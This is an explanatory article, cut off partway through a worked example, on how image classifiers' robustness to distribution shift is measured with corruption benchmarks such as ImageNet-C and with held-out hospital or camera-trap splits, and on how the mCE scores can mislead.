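# Corruption benchmarks and hospital splits: how generalisation to unfamiliar data is measured, and where the measurements mislead

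## What is a distribution shift, and why test for it?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. One occurs, for example, when a pneumonia detector trained on one hospital's X-rays is used on another's. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each image one label from a fixed list. Image classifiers often make more mistakes after a shift, and the usual tests don't detect this. Two kinds of test are meant to measure this drop in accuracy. Corruption benchmarks use algorithms to add noise, blur or simulated fog to ordinary test images. Shifted splits exclude all the data from certain sources, such as whole hospitals, from training and test the model on that data.

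### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a mathematical function $f$ with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. Training begins with $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, and the training program adjusts $f$ step by step to make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

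This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or "ordinary training". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the average training loss as a substitute for the expected loss over the whole distribution that the images come from, which nobody can compute. ERM also ignores where each image came from, so X-rays from three hospitals are pooled together.

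A large model can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some data back. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assigned 70% of the patients at two American hospital systems to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. Validation data is used for decisions that the training procedure leaves open. Here, the researchers used it to decide when to stop training, which they did after three passes through the data without improvement on the validation patients. They used the test patients only for the final score.

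Two collections of photographs recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is much larger. Its standard version, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has 1,000 classes of photographs collected from Flickr and other search engines. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because the test labels are not public, researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images, so the "validation set" in practice serves as a test set. Researchers who need separate validation images have to take them from the training set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable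 Models* (2026) does with 50,000 images.

### What the score covers

With 10,000 test images, chance in the choice of images shifts measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues give this figure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and it applies only to new images from the same distribution. To see what happens when the distribution is almost the same, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from the original image sources, using the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

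One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy was that researchers had overused the old test sets, tuning their models on them for a decade. Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely because later models, which had been tuned more, lost less accuracy than early ones. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends on how the test images were collected, including how strictly the labellers filtered them.

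ImageNet's training and validation images do not follow the same distribution. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that its organisers collected the evaluation images up to three years after the training images. The "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set but contains only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. Randomly splitting a single pool of images comes much closer to giving both sets the same distribution.

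Data from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source is called out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a classifier on both, using photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained it on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animal pictures taken at those locations on other days, for an ID accuracy of about 81%. At nine new locations it mislabelled 41.04%, for an OOD accuracy of about 59%. The new locations were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species, so neither factor explains the drop in accuracy well. Each location is a domain, meaning a group of data with a common origin.

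How large the loss appears depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, error fell to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the proportional rise in error grew from 115% to 140%. Cropping therefore made the classifier appear more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second.

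### Why accuracy falls

A common cause of failure under distribution shift is a spurious correlation, a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can learn to use grass to predict "cow" and may then miss a cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image tagger on such pictures. It correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal.

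In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut for sequence data as a rule that agrees with the correct one on every training input and is shorter to state. A learner biased towards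 simple rules will therefore tend to pick the shortcut.

The pneumonia study shows the same thing with patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Zech and colleagues scored their detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance. A rule that ranked each X-ray by its hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled data. A neural network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so it could have used the same rule. The detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana.

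To test this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on its home patients. When they differed roughly tenfold, its ID score on home patients rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana, which suggests that the detector was relying more on which hospital an image came from.

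Distribution shifts do not always hurt performance. In two of the study's five comparisons, the detector did not score clearly lower at the new hospital than where it was trained. Both tests took place in Indiana, though, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

### Other influences on the result

Many other aspects of training affect how well a model performs under a shift. One is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or recoloured ones, so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. It helps even without a shift. Krizhevsky reports a CIFAR-10 error of 18% without it and 11% with it. It can help more under a shift if the alterations resemble the differences between domains, as random recolouring might when a new camera produces different colours.

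Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before training on the task. Beery's camera-trap classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining saves time and data, but it makes it less clear which data are unfamiliar to the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared retraining a whole ImageNet network with retraining only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen styles, and retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the apparent generalisation therefore came from ImageNet. On sketches from another dataset, PACS, which look little like ImageNet photographs, retraining the whole network gave 77.1% and retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%.

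Chance can also affect how well a model does on shifted data. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the network. Two runs that differ only in seed produce different models, and one may do better than the other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole comparison of training methods three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in all, to avoid mistaking a lucky run for a better method.

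### The formal problem

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, give each domain $d$ its own distribution $P_d$ over images and labels. The training data is a mixture of domains with weights $q_d^{\text{train}}$, and the test data is a mixture with other weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

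Write $D^{\text{train}}$ for the domains with a positive weight in training and $D^{\text{test}}$ for those with a positive weight in the test. Domain generalisation is the case in which the two sets have no member in common. The task is to use data from the training domains alone to find a function $f$ that makes the expected loss on the test domains small:

$$D^{\text{train}} \cap D^{\text{test}} = \emptyset, \qquad \min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{\text{test}}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

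A model cannot be expected to generalise to a new domain without further assumptions, because the new domain could reverse every pattern in the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that any method must assume something stays constant across domains, and that different methods make different assumptions about what that is. Choosing between models is also difficult, because validation data from the training domains may favour a model that relies on a spurious correlation, while validation data from the test domain reveals information about a domain that is meant to be unseen.

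Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because unlabelled data from the test domain is available during training. For example, a hospital may share its scans without the diagnoses, and the model can still learn what those scans look like. In subpopulation shift, every test domain occurs in the training data and only the proportions change. A satellite image classifier may be trained on far more images of the Americas than of Africa, for example, and the usual aim is to do well on the region where the model performs worst. Corruption benchmarks test what the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) calls single-source domain generalisation. The model trains on one clean dataset, and each type of corruption acts as a new domain.

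A fall in accuracy from the training domains to the test domains does not by itself measure the effect of the shift, because the test domains may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat, which are harder to pick out where the crop grows more densely, even for a model trained on those fields. They prefer to check this by adding some data from the test domains to the training set and scoring the new model on the same test images. If accuracy recovers, the images were not too hard in themselves. In a dataset of police stops in New York, they found that performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training on the groups with the worst performance did not narrow the differences. They attributed the differences to noisier data and left the dataset out of the collection.

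### Synthetic and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts from natural ones. A shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two synthetic corruption benchmarks. Every damaged picture has a clean original with the same object and label, so the damage alone accounts for any change in the model's answer. The experimenter chooses the type and strength of the damage and can apply it to any collection of images. However, thick fog may hide the object altogether, and an error on such a picture reflects lost information as well as a fragile model. The method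 also covers only changes that somebody can write as an algorithm, and nobody has one for the way street scenes differ between two countries.

Natural splits include such changes without anyone having to describe them. Camelyon17-WILDS, for instance, consists of tissue images from five hospitals and keeps whole hospitals out of training. But many things change together in a natural split. From one camera trap to the next, the lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and frequency of each species can all differ. *WildIng* (2026) tests a larger shift, from the African savanna to the semi-arid south-west of the United States. If accuracy falls on a split like this, researchers cannot identify the cause from the fall alone, and they cannot vary one factor while holding the others constant.

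In both families, researchers chose the shifts. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose fifteen types of corruption for ImageNet-C. Koh and colleagues deliberately kept datasets on which ordinary training showed a large drop in performance and left out others, including some shifts in product reviews, where the drop was modest. Their collection is useful for finding improvements but is a poor basis for estimating how much shifts hurt in general. If the test domains were a random sample of all the domains a model might meet, its average score over them would estimate its score on the next one. The precision of that estimate would depend heavily on the number of domains, and ten thousand images from one hospital would count as only one domain. No benchmark has such a sample, so it is unclear how well a score on a few chosen shifts predicts performance on others.

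## How is a corrupted-image benchmark built?

To build a corruption benchmark, researchers take labelled test images, write an algorithm for each type of corruption, and apply it to every image at several fixed severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C this way from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using fifteen corruption types in four groups, at five severities each. ImageNet-C therefore has 75 corrupted versions of every image, or 3.75 million images in all. They also supplied one extra corruption type per group, so that researchers can tune a method without using the fifteen test types.

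| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise resembles the grain in a picture taken in poor light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. The grouping is loose. Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies, but contrast counts as digital even though it also depends on the light.

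Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of clean images and $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to the model. The definition of corruption robustness is meant to weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. ImageNet-C instead includes each combination of type and severity once per image, so frost counts as much as low-light noise, although poor light is far more common than ice on the lens for most cameras.

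Each image also has only one type of damage, whereas a photograph taken at dusk from a moving car may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, also applied one type of damage per image when testing models that answer questions about images, with 19 corruption types and five severities. They argue that this makes it easier to find the cause of a change in the answer, but accept that mixed damage may be closer to some real uses.

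### Four of the algorithms

The software library YAMLE contains a copy of the authors' public code, adapted to handle images of different sizes. It gives these settings for four of the types:

| Setting | Edition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
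| Defocus blur: disk radius in pixels | ImageNet-C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fog: strength | ImageNet-C | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| JPEG: quality (lower is worse) | ImageNet-C | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. For most corruptions the code first divides these by 255, so they run from 0 to 1.

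**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the standard deviation in the table. The code then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, the standard deviations for severities 1 to 5 are about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97. A draw one standard deviation above zero therefore raises a colour value of 100 to 120 at severity 1 and to 197 at severity 5. At severity 5, about 19% of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 255, and the differences among the values at each end are lost.

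**Defocus blur** replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a slightly soft-edged disk around it. The disk covers 29 pixels at severity 1, 49 at severity 2 and 317 at severity 5. A single white pixel on a black background falls from 255 to about 9 at severity 1 and about 5 at severity 2. At severity 5 it falls below 1, the smallest step on the brightness scale. Large objects remain visible, but thin lines and fine textures disappear.

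**Fog** begins with a random cloud pattern. The code sets random heights on a coarse grid, fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller offsets. It then mixes the pattern into the picture. If the brightest value in the picture is 1, a colour value $x$ becomes

$$x' = \frac{x + s\,h}{1 + s}$$

where $s$ is the strength in the table and $h$ is the height of the cloud pattern at that pixel, between 0 and 1. Take two pixels with values of 50 and 200, under equally thick fog. The difference between them shrinks from 150 to 60 at severity 1, 50 at severity 2, 43 at severities 3 and 4, and 38 at severity 5. A second setting, which controls how patchy the fog is, also changes. It accounts for the whole difference between severities 3 and 4.

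**JPEG compression** divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Because each pattern spans the whole block, the change in any one pixel depends on the other 63. Lower quality means larger steps, so more of the weak patterns round to zero. With the standard JPEG tables, the average brightness of a block can take only values 4 apart at severity 1, 5.5 apart at severity 2 and about 14 apart at severity 5.

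The amount of random variation differs considerably between corruption types. Each image gets a unique fog cloud. The frost algorithm overlays a random crop from one of only five pictures of frost, which are reused across 250,000 images. JPEG compression, contrast and pixelation have no random element.

### The CIFAR-10 edition

CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of damage to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. According to the release page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the images in each file are ordered by severity, from the full test set at severity 1 to the same images at severity 5. The fifteen test types produce 750,000 images, and the four extra types bring the total to 950,000, the figure given in rbalestr-lab's dataset guide, *CIFAR-10-C*.

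CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, against 224 for the standard ImageNet-C images, so CIFAR-10-C uses weaker settings. Its strongest JPEG compression, at quality 40, is milder than the weakest in ImageNet-C, at quality 25. Its strongest Gaussian noise falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Defocus blur is more nearly proportional to image size, with a radius at severity 5 of between 4% and 5% of the image's width in both benchmarks. At the three lowest severities, however, the CIFAR blur disk is smaller than one pixel, so the only blur comes from the softening of its edge. At severity 1, each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value. Severity 5 therefore represents different amounts of damage in the two benchmarks.

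The small edition may also be a poor substitute for the large one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier draft of the 2019 paper, stated that results on 32 by 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger images. The 2019 paper offers CIFAR-10-C without repeating the warning, and the notes to its code recommend CIFAR-10-C for quicker experiments. It takes much less computation to run, but a method that works on it still needs a test on larger images.

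### What a severity level measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the severities by hand and give no rule for choosing them. For most types of damage, the levels run from mild to strong, but severity 3 of fog is not necessarily equivalent to severity 3 of noise.

The same severity level can change an image by different amounts, depending on the corruption. Fog and the contrast corruption both shrink the differences between pixels, and the contrast corruption does so by pulling every colour value towards the image's average. At severity 1, each leaves 40% of the original difference between two pixels, if the fog is equally thick over both pixels. At severity 5, fog leaves 25% and the contrast corruption leaves 5%. Saturation, one of the extra types, drains colour from the image at severities 1 and 2 but exaggerates it at severities 3 to 5.

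One way to measure how difficult a corruption is is by a model's error rate. AlexNet, the older network the benchmark uses as its reference, gets 43.5% of clean images wrong. Averaged over the five severities, its error is 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error on the same type. This makes the types more comparable, but AlexNet's errors only show how difficult each type is for AlexNet.

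The hardest type of corruption may be different for another model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares two versions of Inception v3, an image classifier. The version with ordinary training was less accurate under Gaussian noise (40.3%) than under fog (60.0%). The other, trained on images with added Gaussian noise, was more accurate under noise (67.5%) than under fog (54.0%).

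Even within one type, a fixed setting can affect two images differently. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that brightening a picture makes objects harder to see if it is already bright and easier to see if it is dark. They therefore graded each damaged image by its result, using visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visible information in the original image $x$ survives in the damaged image $x'$. Their measure of damage is

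$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')\big)$$

The amount of damage is 0 for an undamaged image and 1 when no visual information is left. For each corruption, settings were drawn at random from the whole range, the damage to each image was computed, and accuracy was measured at each amount of damage. A smooth falling curve was then fitted to the results. The model's score is the area under this curve, which equals its average accuracy over damage from 0 to 1.

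Measured this way, the five ImageNet-C settings leave much of the range empty. Shen and colleagues divided the range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. They found low coverage in ImageNet-C, even though it has 250,000 images per corruption, compared with 50,000 in their own test sets. Gaps between neighbouring levels may not matter much if accuracy falls smoothly. The images also cluster at certain amounts of damage, which is a bigger problem because those amounts dominate the average.

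The team also tested people, which the original benchmark did not. On a crowdsourcing site, 7,718 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers mapped the models' 1,000 classes to the same 16. No model matched people over the whole range of damage, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. Different types of noise affected people similarly but the networks differently, so a person's impression that two corruptions are equally severe is a poor guide to how a model will handle them.

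The VIF-based scale works only for damage to pixel values, so it cannot grade geometric changes such as stretching. It also gives every amount of damage equal weight, although few cameras produce ruined pictures as often as nearly perfect ones. Shen and colleagues note that users could change the weights to suit an application, for instance by giving heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic.

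*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, uses a different formula to match the strength of its corruption types, based on the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM is 1 when two images are identical. The target was 0.7 for colour changes, blur, loss of quality and weather, but 0.2 for noise. Its creators chose these values by trial so that the corruptions would look about equally strong, which equal SSIM alone did not achieve.

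They then checked the targets with a user study on five corruptions, one from each family. Participants saw a clean frame beside three damaged versions, with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one with clearly visible but plausible damage. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's setting 87.14% of the time on average. This is good evidence that each setting looks moderate for its own type, but weaker evidence that the types match one another in severity, because participants compared strengths within one type and had only three widely spaced options.

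### When the object disappears

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". At the upper end, the damage may remove the object that the label names. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) leaves out severity 5 on the grounds that it often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical. The benchmark tests steering, which here means editing a model's internal representation of an image to remove the effect of something, such as a corruption. The aim is to recover the model's answer to the clean image, and no edit can be expected to do that if the object is no longer visible.

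They judged this from example pictures and did not count how often people fail to recognise the object. When they tested CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, its accuracy fell most at severity 5, but that could also be because the model is fragile.

The case for keeping severity 5 is that a benchmark needs hard images to separate strong models. These models all do about equally badly on unrecognisable images, so including some does little harm to a ranking. But such images make the absolute error misleading, because even a perfect classifier would get many of them wrong. They can also hide differences between weak models. AlexNet's average error under impulse noise is 92.3%, close to the 99.9% that random guessing among 1,000 classes would give, and its error at severity 5 is presumably closer still. Reporting each severity separately would let readers check whether a model's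 gains come from images that people can still recognise.

### The effect of JPEG storage

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files so, as they point out, an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The other way to run the benchmark is to apply the corruptions in memory and pass each damaged image directly to the model.

Testing on images corrupted in memory can give very different scores from testing on the published files. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports both scores for an Inception v3 network trained on noisy images. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate on images corrupted in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

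The effect on comparisons between methods is just as large. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on test images corrupted in memory, a gain of 27 percentage points, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published files, a gain of less than 4 points. A likely explanation is that the network had learned to ignore noise that varies independently at each pixel, and that compression changes this pattern just enough to make it unfamiliar.

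Compression may not explain every difference, however. Under defocus blur, the network with ordinary training fell from 40.3% in memory to 31.1% on the published files. Blur has already removed most of the fine detail that JPEG would discard, so a loss of 9 points is surprising. Something else may also have differed, such as how the images were resized or cropped to the network's input size.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say in the notes to their code that they strongly prefer the published files, because everyone then tests on the same images. Corruptions applied in memory use new random numbers on each run unless the researcher fixes the seed. Compressing the published files after corrupting them is also realistic, since a camera adds noise before it compresses the picture. Applying corruptions in memory is better for studying the effect of one type of damage, because nothing else changes.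 Taori and colleagues treated the two forms as separate tests and ran 18 corruption types in both. If a table mixes scores from the two forms, apparent differences between methods may come from how the images were stored.

The published CIFAR-10-C images do not have this problem. They come as arrays of numbers, and the 2.9 GB file on the release page matches the size of 950,000 uncompressed 32-by-32-pixel images.

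### Depth and medical images

The ImageNet-C algorithms do not account for how far objects are from the camera. Their fog can fade a nearby dog as much as the hills behind it, while real fog hides distant things more. Their defocus blur softens the whole picture equally, although a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp. ImageNet-3DCC, a later variant, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and varies the fog and blur to match. This makes the effects more consistent with the scene, but errors in the estimated distances carry over into the corrupted images.

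Many of the fifteen types, such as snow, also make little sense outside ordinary photography. MedMNIST-C, a benchmark of small medical images, uses corruptions suited to each kind of imaging, such as air bubbles and stain deposits on tissue slides.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that researchers should not train a model on the ImageNet-C corruptions, though they may use ImageNet and any other data they like. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that people do this well, and can easily make sense of a photograph with a new Instagram filter. A model trained on the fifteen test types could score well by learning only those types, and researchers would then overestimate its robustness.

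The rule on training with the test corruptions became less strict between the 2018 draft and the 2019 paper. The draft said that researchers should not train a network on any of the 75 corruptions, and offered the four extra types for training or validation. The 2019 paper discourages training on the test corruptions and asks researchers to state clearly whether they have done so. It allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary data augmentation such as cropping and mirroring.

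It is hard to draw a line between permitted and forbidden distortions. The Inception v3 network from the JPEG comparison was trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, almost the same as the 0.38 used at severity 5. Its reported overall average leaves out the Gaussian noise test. But on images corrupted in memory, the training also raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise. Both of those tests stayed in the average, so leaving out Gaussian noise removed only part of the advantage. The extra types raise a similar problem, because a researcher who tunes a method on speckle noise is tuning it on something close to three of the test corruptions.

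The rule also assumes that researchers know what is in their training data. That is reasonable for ImageNet, but much less so for huge collections of web images, which may include many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs. This concern led to LAION-C, a later benchmark with less familiar kinds of damage.

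## How are the corruption results averaged, and what does the average hide?

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduce them to one number in two steps. For each corruption type $c$, they average the error rates $E_{s,c}^f$ of model $f$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same average for AlexNet. The result is the corruption error (CE). The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen CEs:

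$$\bar{E}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + \dots + E_{5,c}^f}{5}, \qquad \text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\bar{E}_c^f}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f$$

Researchers usually write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. An mCE of 80 means that the model makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruption types, not that it gets 80% of the images wrong.

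A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, clean ones included. Relative mCE is meant to isolate the damage that the corruptions do. It subtracts each model's clean error at every severity before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

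The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think clean error is subtracted only once from the sum of the five error rates. The published results don't fit that reading. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network from 2015) averages about 46.7% error, 22.8 points above its clean error of 23.9%. AlexNet averages 60.7%, 17.2 points above its clean error of 43.5%. The ratio of these increases is about 133%, close to the published 132%. Subtracting clean error only once would give 81%.

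### ResNet-50's score, type by type

The table lists the published values for ResNet-50. Its error rates are the product of its CE and AlexNet's error, so they are approximate.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61 | 75 | 97 |
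| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

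The fifteen CEs add up to 1,153, an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding the individual values. The average hides wide variation between corruptions. ResNet-50 makes just over half as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images, but almost nine-tenths as many under frosted glass blur.

### Did networks become more robust?

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both scores to ask whether years of progress on ImageNet had also made networks more robust.

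| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that robustness itself had barely changed. The two scores also rank some networks differently. For example, VGG-19 with batch normalisation does better than ResNet-18 on mCE but worse on relative mCE.

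Higher clean accuracy does not guarantee a better score on either corruption measure. DenseNet-121, whose layers take input from many earlier layers, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both corruption measures. The much larger ResNeXt-101 does better than ResNet-50 on clean images and on both corruption measures.

Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet depends on how robustness is defined. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to an average of 21.1% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to 39.2%. The two networks lose about the same number of percentage points, but AlexNet had less accuracy to lose and loses most of that under impulse noise. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros,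 Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines robustness to a corruption as the share of clean accuracy a network keeps. AlexNet keeps 37% on average and ResNet-50 keeps 52%, so ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by that definition.

### An example in which the score decides the winner

Suppose a benchmark has only two corruption types, noise and brightness, with one severity each. Two models, A and B, have these error rates:

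| | Clean | Noisy | Brightened | Mean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 25 | 60 | 30 | **45** | 70.8 | **54.2** |
| Model B | 10 | 72 | 20 | 46 | **65.0** | 101.7 |

Mean error is the unweighted average of the error rates on the two kinds of corrupted image. A's error rate is 12 points lower than B's under noise and 10 points higher under changed brightness, so A's mean error is one point lower.

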